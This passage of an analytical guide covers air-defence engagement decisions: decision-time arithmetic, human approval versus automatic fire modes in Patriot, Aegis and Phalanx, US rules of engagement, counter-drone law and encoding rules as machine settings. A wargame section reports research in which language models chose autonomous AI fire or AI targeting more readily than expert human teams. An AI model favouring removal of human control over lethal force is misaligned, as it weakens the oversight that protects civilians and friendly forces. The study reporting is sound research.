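where *R* is the distance to the target, *θ* the angle of fire and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. A round fired at 60 degrees at a base 2 kilometres away is in the air for about 27 seconds. Suppose that the radar picks it up after 5 seconds and the system needs another 5 to predict where it will land. Suppose also that the gun's rounds take 2 seconds to reach it and must do so 3 seconds before it lands. That leaves about 12 seconds. In the C-RAM procedure that the Army taught, certifying the target, approving fire and taking a last look for friendly aircraft would all have to fit into those 12 seconds.

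Rockets fired from close by can leave even less time. Israeli authorities have long told residents of Sderot, a town beside the Gaza Strip, that they have about 15 seconds to reach shelter once the alarm sounds. The crew of a battery defending the town may see the rocket's track slightly before the alarm, but its interceptor must reach the rocket within the same short period.

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves, so the curve of the earth hides it from a ship's radar until it is fairly close. The radar horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.1 × (√*a* + √*m*), where *a* is the height of the antenna and *m* is the height of the missile, both in metres. An antenna at 20 metres can detect a missile at 3 metres from about 25 kilometres. Suppose the missile flies at 300 metres a second, a typical subsonic speed, and the ship must hit it at least 2 kilometres away. Subtracting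 the same 15 seconds for confirmation and interceptor flight leaves the officers a little over a minute to decide. At 900 metres a second, they have about 11 seconds. Both figures are best cases, since reflections from the waves can delay detection until the missile is well inside the horizon.

Ballistic missiles are faster than any of these, but radars can detect them from much farther away. General Caine said the lieutenant in the Patriot battery at Al Udeid had about 120 seconds to deal with every missile in the salvo.

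### Four ways to divide the decision

A commander with these numbers can have the crew approve shots individually or in groups, let the system fire unless someone vetoes the shot, or let it fire automatically within preset limits.

Having an operator approve each shot makes the most use of what the crew knows but the sensors don't detect. If the operator doesn't respond, because a cable is cut or they have left their post, the system holds its fire. The main objection is speed. Grigoraș and Mușat argue that operators who must examine every track and start every weapon by hand cannot fight several drones at once, and that this work distracts them from identifying aircraft. They give no figures for how many drones a crew can handle, but the arithmetic supports their argument for large raids.

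A required approval can also become a formality when time is short. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote American diplomats on an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve what the weapon recommends. The diplomats argued that such an operator controls every shot but exercises little or no judgement. Someone with 3 seconds per drone is probably close to that position. Whether people use longer periods well depends on attention and training.

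With group approval, an officer makes one decision about all 20 drones. Instead of 3 seconds for each drone, the officer has 65 seconds to judge whether the tracks belong together and whether anything friendly could be among them. This works well if the drones came from the same direction at the same speed and no friendly flight is due. But if a returning helicopter has flown into the middle of them, the approval covers the helicopter too. The software should therefore apply the approval only to the tracks the officer saw, and require a new approval for any that join later. Without that restriction, the officer has approved a class of targets rather than a specific group. If nobody approves, for instance because the officer is distracted, the defence fires at none of the 20 drones.

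When the operator has a veto instead of having to approve each shot, the system announces a target, waits, and fires unless someone objects. The advantage is that the operator doesn't need to respond when the target is an obvious attacker, and can spend the time on doubtful tracks. But the system can't distinguish an operator who has checked the target and agrees from one who is looking at another screen.

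A veto also does not give a person more time to check tracks. Suppose they need 10 seconds to check a track properly, so they can check 6 of the 20 slow drones in 65 seconds. They check the same 6 under either rule, but the defence will not fire at the other 14 if each shot needs approval, and will fire at all 14 unchecked if the person has only a veto.

The length of the veto period is also a choice. The software can fire as soon as it confirms a track, which leaves no time to object, or wait until the last moment for a safe interception. Waiting gives the person the whole decision time but rules out a second shot. Operators can destroy some interceptor missiles in flight, which extends the veto by a few seconds, but they can't recall bullets.

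Firlej and Taeihagh use two imaginary weapons to ask when a veto counts as control. People set up both weapons, which then select particular targets by themselves. After that, nobody can override Weapon A, and a person who wants to override Weapon B has very little time to do it. A is usually called "out of the loop" and B "on the loop", but if the time is too short to use, the two weapons will behave identically in every engagement. Firlej and Taeihagh conclude that what matters is whether a person can actually stop the weapon, and that operators need guidance on when they should. They were writing about the 2012 directive, but the problem does not depend on its wording. Some people have proposed a minimum review time as a remedy.

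Under automatic fire within preset limits, officers decide in advance which area, heights, speeds and trajectories qualify, and the system fires at anything that fits unless someone intervenes. A supervisor may be able to switch it off, but rarely in time to save a particular target. The arrangement suits defence against mortar rounds, which hardly anything friendly resembles, and it leaves the most time for second shots. Its weakness is that something the officers did not anticipate could fit the limits, such as an air ambulance on an unannounced flight.

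Because nobody reviews individual shots, this arrangement depends on what Firlej and Taeihagh call control by design, meaning confidence built on testing and legal review before use. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official now at the Centre for the Governance of AI, on the minimum requirement, which is that a system must not exceed the authority a person has delegated to it. That is a sensible test of whether a system keeps to its limits, but a system with bad limits could pass it and still shoot down the air ambulance.

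Commanders can also combine these arrangements. Grigoraș and Mușat propose that a person identify the track and the system do the rest. This is attractive for a slow drone because the person does not have to attend to the launcher. But it still requires one human decision per track, so it has the same limit as individual approval once the raid is large enough.

### When to switch

If a person needs *c* seconds to check a track and *n* tracks arrive together, that person can properly approve each shot only when *n* × *c* is no greater than the decision time. With 65 seconds to decide and 10 seconds per check, one person can check at most six drones. If more arrive, a crew has to group the tracks, add people, or let the system fire at some of them without an individual check.

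A lack of time alone does not justify the last of these. An operator with half a second to decide about an unknown aircraft knows no more about it than one with a minute, and usually less. The choice also depends on what else is in the air, and the hypothetical figures below illustrate how much.

Suppose that the software flags every attacking drone and wrongly flags 1 per cent of friendly aircraft. The base has one interceptor for each target, and each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting whatever it is fired at. Suppose also that a person who checks a track never gets it wrong, although this overstates human accuracy. This example compares individual approval with automatic fire on two nights.

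| | Quiet night: 1 drone, 100 friendly aircraft | Raid: 20 drones, 1 friendly helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| Drones getting through, individual approval | 0.3 | 15.8 |
| Drones getting through, automatic fire | 0.3 | 6 |
| Friendly aircraft hit, individual approval | 0 | 0 |
| Friendly aircraft hit, automatic fire | 0.7 | 0.007 |

On the quiet night, automatic fire gains nothing and will probably destroy a friendly aircraft. During the raid, it stops almost ten more drones, at a risk to the helicopter of less than 1 per cent. Individual approval would be better in the raid only if losing the helicopter were more than about 1,400 times as bad as letting a drone through. If the crew can order the helicopter to stay away, automatic fire no longer puts it at risk.

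The comparison depends heavily on the 1 per cent figure, so the poor results of drone detectors in unfamiliar surroundings matter here. It also depends on errors being independent. If the raid began with a jammer that disrupted the IFF equipment, the risk to the helicopter would be much higher than 1 per cent on the same night that the crew had switched to automatic fire.

Grigoraș and Mușat offer a looser rule, under which fully autonomous fire may be acceptable where the risk of using the weapon is minimal or the threat is severe. The first condition is sound, but the second is too permissive on its own. A severe threat lowers the certainty a crew needs before firing, but it doesn't change whether the target is an airliner. A better rule would require both that individual approval is too slow and that almost nothing within the limits could be friendly.

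A crew with 12 seconds also has no time to debate which arrangement to use. The commander has to decide beforehand who may order a switch and under what conditions, for example when there are more than six confirmed tracks and no scheduled flights. The order also needs an end point, because friendly aircraft return after a raid, some of them damaged and without working radios, and a system that nobody has switched back to individual approval could fire on them.

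### What Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx allow

The three best-known systems can all fire either with human approval or automatically. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which the crew must order each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the system begins engagements itself but the crew can intervene.

Aegis has more settings, and Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes four in *Army of None* (2018). In Manual, people carry out the engagement. Semi-Auto automates some of the preparation and Auto SM automates more, but despite their names, both still require a person to act before a missile launches. Aegis fires by itself only in Auto-Special, at whatever meets the parameters the crew has entered, and the crew can still stop it.

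| System and published mode | Nearest arrangement | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Individual approval | No launch |
| Patriot, automatic | Automatic within limits, with a veto | Launch |
| Aegis, Manual, Semi-Auto or Auto SM | Individual approval | No launch |
| Aegis, Auto-Special | Automatic within limits, with a veto | Launch |
| Phalanx, man-in-the-loop | Individual approval | No fire |
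| Phalanx, autonomous | Automatic within limits | Fire |
| Phalanx, integrated | Depends on the system directing the gun | Depends on that system |

The modes are a rough fit. None is clearly a group approval, though an officer could approve a group of targets verbally and leave an operator to press the button for each one. The two automatic missile modes combine preset limits with a veto, but it isn't clear from their names how long the veto lasts. It can hardly last long when Phalanx is defending against a missile that has already come through the outer defences, because the gun has a short range and a missile at 300 metres a second covers 2 kilometres in under 7 seconds.

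### Experts choose a firing mode in a wargame

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame set in 2026 in which 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, chose between automatic and manual fire. An earlier version of the paper covered 107 of these experts, who came from universities, intelligence agencies, the armed forces and government.

The players acted as deputy cabinet officials advising the US president. Chinese militia boats were crowding an American carrier group near Taiwan, Chinese fighters were flying over it, and someone on a boat had fired at a helicopter. According to the briefing, the crews' existing defences could not respond fast enough. The admiral wanted permission to turn on a new AI system that linked all the ships' defences, distinguished friend from foe and chose targets. It could run by itself or leave the decision to fire to a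 person. It would be 25 to 30 per cent more effective running by itself, because it could engage targets faster.

Each team received one of four descriptions of the system. Tests had shown that it assessed threats correctly either 70 to 85 per cent or 95 to 99 per cent of the time, and the crew had either basic or thorough training. The teams then chose from a list of orders, as many as they liked. Three of them concerned the new system:

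- The AI chooses the target and fires.
- The AI chooses the target and a person decides whether to fire.
- A person chooses the target and decides whether to fire.

The other orders ranged from firing at nearby Chinese vessels to holding fire in all circumstances. None of them allowed the system to fire while an officer watched and could stop it, so a team that wanted this had to choose between fully automatic fire and approving each shot.

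Lamparth and colleagues do not include in their results the number of human teams that chose each order, which would be the most useful figure here. They mainly compare the human choices with those of language models that played the same game. GPT-3.5 chose automatic fire more often than the human teams did, and GPT-4 was more likely than the teams to let the AI pick targets while a person fired. The paper's aggressiveness score does not distinguish between the three orders above, because it counts them all as aggressive, including the one in which a person does everything. The researchers have released their data, apart from details that would identify players, so others could count the choices.

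Neither the system's accuracy nor the crew's training had a statistically significant effect on the human teams. Experts probably do care whether a weapon is wrong 1 time in 100 or 30 times in 100, so the sample may have been too small to show it. If the teams were split evenly, 24 saw each level of accuracy. With groups that small, even a difference between 6 teams choosing automatic fire in one group and 12 in the other would not be significant by the usual standard.

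In the second half of the game, a destroyer in the AI-linked defence opened fire on the militia boats and killed Chinese fishermen. This happened to every team, whatever it had recommended, so the game cannot show whether manual fire would have prevented the deaths. *Artificial Instinct* (National Security Institute, 2024) describes a Stanford game that George Mason University adapted and played in December 2023. The adapted game avoided part of this problem because the staff who played China responded separately to the decisions of a human team and an AI team.

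Later evidence on the firing choice itself is thin. Keating, a journalist, played on the Chinese side in a similar Stanford game in the autumn of 2025. The other players included congressional-style policy staff and China specialists. The system in the game had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests, but every group kept a person in the loop, even as the crisis worsened. Keating does not say how many groups there were, and they made their choices in a conference room rather than in combat.

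In that game too, the system opened fire, this time on an American ship, even though Keating's group had insisted on giving the final order. The designers had scripted the malfunction, but it still illustrates that a rule requiring approval offers no protection if the machine can fire without it.

Unlike a crew under mortar fire, these players were also weighing deterrence. An automatic defence can deter an opponent, who may keep away knowing that nobody will hesitate to fire. Keating recounts a thought experiment by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, in which President Kennedy enforces the 1962 blockade of Cuba with a system programmed to fire on any Soviet ship that tries to cross. The threat might have been more believable than one that depended on Kennedy's nerve, but the machine would have had to interpret an ambiguous manoeuvre by a ship from a nuclear power. This is a reason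 for governments not to use automatic fire against crewed boats in a crisis, but it has little bearing on rockets already falling on a base.

Language models are no substitute for the missing human data. Lamparth and colleagues found no significant difference between the orders their models gave when told that all the players were strict pacifists and when told that they were all aggressive sociopaths. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe AI players that avoided war over several turns of a border crisis, a result the two had not expected from earlier studies. The models in the 2024 game are also several generations old.

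Research on military users is more relevant to the people who will work under the chosen mode. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the US Military Academy with the general public and finds the military group better calibrated about AI and less prone to automation bias, which is accepting a machine's output without adequate checking. It also warns that standard procedures can undo this advantage if they require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An order to switch to automatic fire at the seventh drone is such a procedure, so the threshold should be based on error rates measured at that base.

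## Writing rules of engagement for a defended position

After settling when a person decides whether to fire and when the machine decides, a commander still has to specify in the rules of engagement what either may fire at.

### Where the rules come from

The rules draw on law, national policy and the needs of the operation. Most countries keep theirs secret, so the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) provides a public menu of rules that any country can use. Under its scheme, national policy can restrict what the law permits but can't authorise what the law forbids. For example, the law of armed conflict tolerates some harm to civilians in an attack if the harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage, but a government may order its forces not to attack if they foresee any such harm. Commanders further down can likewise restrict the rules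 they receive but not exceed them, so a crew may fire only when every level above it permits the shot.

The United States has standing rules of engagement, dated 2005, which the Department of Defense (2023) released with the classified passages removed. The Secretary of Defense approves the rules and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues them. Commanders adapt them to a mission by choosing from a numbered list of extra measures. Measures 001 to 099 need the Secretary's approval, and measures 100 to 199 need the approval of a combatant commander in charge of a whole region. Lower commanders may use the rest unless a superior has forbidden it.

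A subordinate who wants to change the rules sends a message naming the measure and the reason for it. In one sample message, a task force asks for pepper spray because of crime around its bases. Requests that need the Secretary's approval go through the chairman. A commander can tighten the rules without permission but must notify the Secretary as soon as practicable. This notice helps guard against missed attacks, since a cautious local order can otherwise leave a base exposed without anyone in Washington knowing.

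The two documents have opposite defaults for weapons and tactics that the rules don't mention. American commanders overseas may use any lawful weapon or tactic that nobody has restricted. Under the Sanremo scheme, a commander must assume that an action the rules don't mention is forbidden, except in self-defence. If a drafter forgets to mention jammers, an American commander overseas may still use them, but a commander under the Sanremo scheme may use them only in self-defence. Inside the United States, the Pentagon applies separate standing rules for the use of force, which require the Secretary's consent for any weapon or tactic not already approved.

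Operations officers usually draft the rules with a lawyer beside them. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, a US Army manual, tells lawyers to learn what the weapons can do and operators to learn the legal limits, so that they "speak the same language". Automated defences make the rules harder to write because no sensor measures hostile intent.

### What counts as hostile

A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property it has chosen to protect. It includes force used directly to obstruct the forces' mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of them. A mortar round in the air is already a hostile act, so nobody has to judge the intent behind it. A drone flying towards a base has usually not used force yet, so the crew has to judge the intent of whoever sent it.

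Cole and colleagues break hostile intent into capability and intention, and require a reasonable belief based on everything known at the time. Their examples of warning signs include an attack profile, an approach to within weapon range, and failure to answer a query. They say no checklist is conclusive. A lost hobby drone, or a light aircraft whose pilot is on the wrong frequency, could show several of these signs. The Pentagon withheld its list for airborne objects but released the reasons for caution, including civilian traffic, aircraft in distress, defectors and hijacked aircraft.

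Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, crews don't need to see a hostile act or hostile intent before firing on it. Their decision depends on whether the object belongs to that force. An enemy drone flying home is still a legitimate target, whereas in self-defence a crew may fire only while the threat continues.

In a war, the decision to fire therefore depends mostly on positive identification, the degree of certainty about an object that the rules require before fire. The cards that American soldiers carried in Iraq in 2003 defined it as "reasonable certainty" that the target was a legitimate military one. That phrase sets no percentage, so one officer might take it to mean 70 per cent and another 95.

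Force in self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. Under the Sanremo Handbook by Cole and colleagues, force is necessary only if peaceful alternatives have run out, don't exist or would not be enough. The Department of Defense treats a hostile act or hostile intent as enough to make force necessary, and separately instructs forces to de-escalate, including by giving warnings, when time and circumstances permit. A crew that had a minute to radio a warning but didn't would find it harder to justify firing under the Sanremo wording.

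Proportionality in self-defence means using no more force than is needed to stop the threat decisively. The response may be heavier than the attack, so firing an expensive missile at a cheap drone is not a breach. Both documents warn against confusing this with proportionality in the law of armed conflict, which weighs civilian harm against military advantage. In wartime, the commander of a battery inside a town may have to consider both tests, because falling interceptors could harm civilians.

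### Self-defence beside the mission rules

American unit commanders always keep the "inherent right and obligation" to defend their units. If the mission rules let a battery engage only ballistic missiles and a drone dives on the launcher, the crew may still shoot the drone down. A commander can, however, limit self-defence by individual soldiers in the unit, which stops one nervous gunner from starting an engagement.

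The right of self-defence belongs to commanders and soldiers, so an automatic system can act in self-defence only because a person has judged in advance that anything matching its settings is a hostile act or shows hostile intent. This is hard to reconcile with the American test of imminence, which calls for an assessment of all the facts known to US forces at the time. The system uses only the data that people have entered or the sources they have connected to it. This makes no difference for a mortar round, but it could for an aircraft whose pilot has just telephoned the control tower, if nobody has passed that information to the system.

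How close an attack must be to count as imminent is disputed. Under the American rules, imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". The same document uses a narrower test for troops supporting drug enforcement, for whom a hostile action is imminent when all available facts indicate that it is "about to occur".

In the earlier example of a drone at 50 metres a second, the crew could fire under the broad reading once the system had confirmed the track, at 4.5 kilometres. Under the narrowest reading, they would have to wait until the drone was about 1.25 kilometres away, the last point at which they could launch. The 65 seconds between those points are enough for a lost pilot to turn round. Firing early would instead leave time for a second shot if the first one missed, which is the best practical argument for it. The argument against it is that a loose test lets soldiers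 attack people whom nobody has declared hostile but who might become dangerous later. *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, by Colonel Corn, called for recalibrating the American rules on force.

A workable compromise is to call an attack imminent when waiting any longer would lose the defence its last good chance to stop it. This changes little against the drone at 150 metres a second, because the crew has under 12 seconds anyway. Oddly, it also lets a base with slow interceptors fire at an aircraft sooner than a better-equipped base could, so the pilot's safety depends partly on the defender's budget.

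Allies on the same base can have different rules on the use of force. Some countries regard unit self-defence as a right, others as both a right and a duty, and some allow higher commanders to limit it. The Canadian Forces apply their own use-of-force manual to members serving in a coalition unless otherwise specified. American troops under a multinational commander follow the coalition's mission rules if the Secretary agrees, but keep their own right of self-defence. That right covers other American forces nearby, but only the President or the Secretary can extend it to a partner's troops. A drafter has to obtain that authority beforehand, because there will be no time to get it during a drone attack on the partner's barracks.

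### The drafter's choices

For a base, the general principles come down to a few practical choices. Each row of the table gives a strict version of one.

| Choice | A strict rule | Wrongful engagements | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Fire only at rockets and mortar rounds | Almost no aircraft is at risk | Every drone gets through |
| Area | Act only above the base itself | Passing aircraft are safe | Attackers are very close before anyone may act |
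| Evidence | Identify the target by eye | The crew can recognise a friend with a dead radio | No shots in fog, in darkness or at long range |
| Warning | Call by radio and wait 30 seconds | A lost pilot can turn away | A fast drone arrives first |
| Weapon | Try the jammer before the missile | A mistake seldom kills anyone | A drone flying without a radio link keeps coming |
| Authority | Ask regional headquarters | Someone with a wider view checks the shot | The drone may arrive during the call |
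| Lost communications | Fire only in self-defence | The crew spares aircraft it can't ask about | An enemy scout that threatens nobody yet gets away |

Crews receive some of these choices as zones on a map or as a weapons control status, which is a standing order on how sure they must be of a target's identity before they fire.

The area in which the rules allow a defence to engage can matter more than the weapon it uses. If it can act only after a drone crosses a fence 500 metres from a hangar, a drone flying at 50 metres a second will reach the hangar in 10 seconds, too soon for a defence that needs 15 seconds to confirm the track and reach the target. Until recently, commanders at bases in the United States could act only against drones over the defence department's property, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Allows Drone Defense Beyond US Base Perimeters* (2026), which reports that new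 guidance lifted that restriction. The earlier rules were narrower than the statute behind them, which has no fence-line limit.

Cole and colleagues let the drafter set a more precise standard of evidence than "reasonable certainty" by specifying the means of identification, such as IFF, thermal imaging or a match with a flight plan, and how many of them the crew needs. The strictest version allows only visual identification. It permits binoculars but lists thermal imaging as a separate means, so a crew with only a clear thermal image at night would still have to hold fire.

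Suppose that attack drones never answer IFF and never have a flight plan, and that a camera recognises 80 per cent of them. Among harmless aircraft, 5 per cent fail the IFF check, 10 per cent have no flight plan, and the camera mistakes 2 per cent for attack drones. If these errors are independent, the rules compare as follows:

- A rule that requires all three signs exposes 1 harmless aircraft in 10,000 to fire and misses a fifth of the attackers.
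- A rule that requires any two exposes 78 in 10,000 and misses no attackers.

The errors may well not be independent, since an air ambulance on an urgent call could lack both a military code and a flight plan. If every aircraft that fails the IFF check also lacks a plan, the second rule exposes more than 500 in 10,000.

Warnings use up decision time. A 30-second wait leaves the crew 35 of its 65 seconds against the slow drone and is impossible against the fast one. A drone on a programmed route may have no pilot listening, so its silence is weak evidence of intent. The drafter can limit the warning requirement to cases where time permits, but should also state who decides when it doesn't.

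Different weapons require different levels of certainty. Suppose that an object is either an attack drone that would kill four people or a light aircraft with four aboard. By the formula given earlier, a crew should be more than 50 per cent sure that it is a drone before launching a missile. If wrongly jamming the aircraft would do a hundredth as much harm as shooting it down, the threshold for the jammer is about 1 per cent. A single rule for "engagement" that covers both will be too loose for the missile or too strict for the jammer.

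If approval from headquarters takes 40 seconds, 25 seconds remain to engage the slow drone. The Sanremo scheme lets a higher commander "retain" a rule, which then stays dormant until that commander activates it, preferably before the raid. Rules of engagement can also require a person to approve each shot, although Pentagon policy does not. US rules required this in 2021, according to a Pentagon news release that ASDNews carried as *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI*. The difference matters because a commander may be able to change a rule of engagement by message but cannot rewrite policy.

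The drafter also has to decide what authority the crew has when it loses contact with headquarters. Letting the crew use headquarters' full authority keeps the defence working, but gives the decision to people who have just lost contact with the tower and perhaps with the IFF network. Keeping the last order in force is safer if that order has an expiry time, as an order to switch to automatic fire does. American commanders keep the right of self-defence in any case, so the choice mainly affects targets that are not yet an imminent threat.

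### One drone, three bases

Suppose the same object appears 5 kilometres from each of three American bases, flying at 50 metres a second towards the fuel store. It doesn't answer IFF and has no flight plan. It is a drone, but a light aircraft can fly at that speed, so the crew isn't certain. Suppose also that attackers are 50 times as likely as harmless aircraft to produce this evidence, and 10 times as likely to produce the picture that the camera then shows. The figures are invented.

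| | At home, in peacetime | Abroad, occasional attacks | Open war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers among approaching aircraft | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Chance that this is an attack | 0.05% | 34% | 98% |
| Chance after the camera picture | 0.5% | 83% | 99.8% |
| Legal ground for shooting it down | Federal statute, or self-defence | Hostile act or hostile intent | It belongs to a declared hostile force, or self-defence |
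| Who decides | Staff authorised under the statute; the unit commander in self-defence | The unit commander | The air defence commander, or a crew with delegated authority |

In the United States, shooting down or jamming a drone could otherwise break federal laws that protect aircraft and communications. Section 130i of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, sets several of those laws aside so that the Secretary of Defense may authorise service members, civilian employees and trained contractors with security duties to act against a drone that threatens a covered site. They may track it, intercept its control signals, warn its operator, jam it, take it over, confiscate it, or use "reasonable force" to destroy it. Pentagon guidance must require them to consider identifying or warning the operator before they jam the drone or do anything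 stronger, unless this is impracticable, would endanger people, or would damage an investigation or let a suspect escape.

Only some bases are covered sites. The statute lists 11 categories, including nuclear forces, missile defence and major test ranges. In December 2025, Congress widened it to include other closed installations that the Secretary individually certifies as critical to national defence. The earlier text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, had nine categories, and the authority for five of them was due to lapse at the end of 2026. The whole section now runs until 31 December 2030. It may change before then, since Holland & Knight (2026) reported in July that the defence bills for fiscal 2027 contained numerous counter-drone provisions.

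At a base outside the list, the staff can watch the drone on radar and call the police, and the commander keeps the right of self-defence. State and local officers with federal training and certification may now use approved equipment to disable a drone that poses a credible threat, and must report it within 48 hours (Arellano, 2026, *SAFER SKIES Act Gives States Power To Block Drone Risks*).

In one respect the domestic threshold is lower than abroad. The statute lets the Secretary define a threat after consulting the Secretary of Transportation, and Newsmax reports that the current definition includes unauthorised surveillance of designated sites. The crew may therefore jam a drone that is only filming. As a defence against attack, 0.5 per cent is too low to justify even jamming, and firing a missile would be very hard to justify. The crew should call the tower, broadcast a warning and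 then try to jam the drone or take control of it, once the camera has ruled out a light aircraft.

Commanders can't choose these weapons alone, because the Pentagon must coordinate with the Federal Aviation Administration on anything that might affect air safety. The War Department's *Site Selections Announced for Directed-Energy Counter-Drone Program* reports that the two agencies jointly assessed safety before the Pentagon picked five bases to try out lasers and microwave weapons. The statute also requires an annual public report on whether staff brought each drone down "properly or improperly". A November 2026 memo creates a record of what can lead to the opposite error, failing to stop a dangerous drone. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must log delayed or refused counter-drone requests as a "risk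 of inaction".

At the base abroad, the standing rules of engagement apply to the air defence crew, while the rules for the use of force apply to guards doing ordinary security work. The unit commander may order fire if they find hostile intent, without calling Washington. At 34 per cent, that finding would be hard to defend. The figures above already justify using the jammer, and the camera takes only a few seconds. At 83 per cent, with the drone still heading for the fuel store and an attack last week, a commander could reasonably conclude that an attack is imminent. The crew must launch the missile by the time the drone is 1.25 kilometres away. If the drone turns away before then, the case for self-defence weakens, even if the crew is sure whose it is.

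In open war, the crew may destroy an enemy drone that is turning away or only observing. The crew still needs positive identification, though, because an unknown object may not be an enemy one. The 98 per cent in the table depends on friendly aircraft behaving differently from hostile ones. If a neighbouring unit flies the same model of drone without IFF and files no flight plans, an attacker might be only twice as likely as a friendly drone to produce the same evidence. The chance of an attack, before the crew sees the camera picture, then falls to 67 per cent. The camera won't help much either, because the two drones look alike. The most useful rule in that case requires the neighbouring unit to report every launch to the battery before the drone takes off.

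## Turning the rules into machine settings

A launch report protects a friendly drone only if somebody enters it into the defence's software, for example by labelling the drone's track as friendly. The software compares numbers and codes, so people also have to restate every other rule of engagement as an area on a map, a limit on speed or height, a coded reply or a time. Some rules stay almost unchanged, but a rule about intent loses a good deal of its meaning because somebody has to replace intent with things that a radar can measure.

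### Weapons control status, zones and corridors

The broadest setting is the weapons control status. The U.S. Army (2020) gives three levels in its air and missile defence manual:

- Weapons hold: crews fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders it.
- Weapons tight: crews fire only at targets they have identified as hostile under the current rules. This is the normal status.
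- Weapons free: crews may fire at any target they have not positively identified as friendly.

Under weapons tight, a crew may fire only at aircraft identified as hostile, while under weapons free it may fire at any aircraft not identified as friendly. An airliner is neutral, not friendly, so other rules have to protect it under weapons free.

Weapons hold is awkward for automatic systems because it still permits self-defence. If a commander wants an automatic gun to make that exception, somebody has to define an attack in terms the gun's software can test.

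A commander can apply a status to one weapon, one block of airspace or one type of aircraft, for a particular period. For example, a base could be at weapons free for drones below 1,000 metres and at weapons tight for everything else. This arrangement depends on the software classifying aircraft correctly, because a helicopter that it labels a drone comes under the looser order.

Airspace orders open and close missile engagement zones, which are blocks of airspace assigned to missile batteries, and mark routes for friendly aircraft. These routes include return corridors, and the defence normally does not fire at anything flying along one. A no-fire sector limits where a weapon may point, wherever the target is. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US Navy specification for ships' technical manuals, requires those manuals to describe each weapon's non-firing zones. On land, a no-fire sector might keep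 a gun from firing across a town. If the town takes up 30 degrees of the horizon, the gun loses a twelfth of its field of fire, and the base needs another weapon for drones that come from that side.

Crews can also give orders about a single track. "Cease fire" stops further shots at a target but lets missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that also requires the crew to stop those missiles from hitting, if technically possible, so it is the order an officer needs on realising after launch that the target is friendly. Patriot and THAAD, a longer-range Army missile defence, also accept "engage hold", which prevents automatic fire at one track while the rest of the system stays in automatic mode. The U.S. Army uses it mainly to avoid firing twice at the same target.

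### Preset statements on Aegis

When Aegis fires by itself, it follows conditions that the crew has set beforehand in what the Navy calls doctrine statements. These are if-then rules that sailors enter at a console. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, lists what a statement can test:

- where the track is, including its range, bearing and height
- how it is moving, including its speed, its course and how close it will pass
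- the identity that the system or crew has given it
- its IFF reply
- whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater

A simplified statement might read, "If an air track is within a certain range, is closing faster than a certain speed and has no friendly identity, engage it." Other statements only classify tracks. For instance, one might label any track with a friendly military reply and a plausible speed as a friendly aircraft.

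Before a deployment, the crew learns the characteristics of likely threats in the region and writes both general statements and statements for particular threats. It should revise them when the ship moves to another region. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) describe the group that does this work, a doctrine review board of officers and senior enlisted sailors. The board reviews the coming mission and prepares several "packages" of automatic behaviour that the captain can activate. Much of the human judgement in an automatic engagement comes from this earlier meeting, because the captain has only seconds to choose a package during an attack, while the board had much longer to write it.

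A statement that orders fire can't launch anything if the crew has disabled the launchers, and Aegis ships have a keyed fire inhibit switch for this. According to Montgomery, a Navy commander, normal Navy practice puts a human decision before every engagement. Montgomery considers this practice increasingly dangerous as missiles get faster, and gives the invented example of supersonic missiles hitting a destroyer within 5 seconds of the alarm. Faster missiles do leave less time to decide, which supports the general worry, but an invented attack can't show how often this would happen. Requiring a human decision also protects airliners from a badly written statement.

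Ships that share radar data can also share the rules they use to identify tracks. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), an account from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes a network in which one designated ship enters these rules and every other ship applies them. The rules use speed, position relative to borders and airways, and IFF replies. Sharing them makes two ships less likely to give the same aircraft different identities. But if someone enters the edge of an airway wrongly, every ship in the network applies the error, and none will show a conflicting identity that might alert the crews.

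### What the settings leave out

Drafters can write position, speed, height, coded replies and time directly into a statement, but for intent and proportionality they have to use proxies, which are measurable facts that usually accompany what they care about. The settings below are illustrative.

| Written rule | Possible setting | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fire only on a hostile act or hostile intent | Course towards the base, speed, height and distance | Why the aircraft is there |
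| Be reasonably certain of the target | No valid IFF reply and no matching flight plan | Failed equipment and unfiled flights |
| Warn first if time permits | A 20-second wait after an automatic broadcast | Whether the pilot heard it |
| Stop when the threat ends | Cancel if the track turns away | Whether it is leaving or circling |
| Avoid excessive harm to civilians | A no-fire sector over the town | A fair tonight in a field outside the sector |
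| Protect a partner's troops | Their barracks on the list of defended positions | Troops who have left the barracks |

The rule in the last row loses the least when it is turned into a machine setting, because people decide in advance whether self-defence covers the partner's troops, normally in what the U.S. Air Force calls special instructions. Someone can then add the barracks to the list or leave it off.

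Rules about intent lose far more of their meaning when they are turned into machine settings. The U.S. Army's reasons for declaring an aircraft hostile include that it appears to be in an attack posture and that it does not give the right friendly code. Software can test the code, but it can test the posture only after a drafter has defined it, perhaps as heading within 10 degrees of the base while descending. Every aircraft landing on the base's own runway would meet that definition. Drones may also count as hostile for "surveilling" a friendly force, but a radar track of a circling drone looks the same whether the drone is filming the base or something else nearby.

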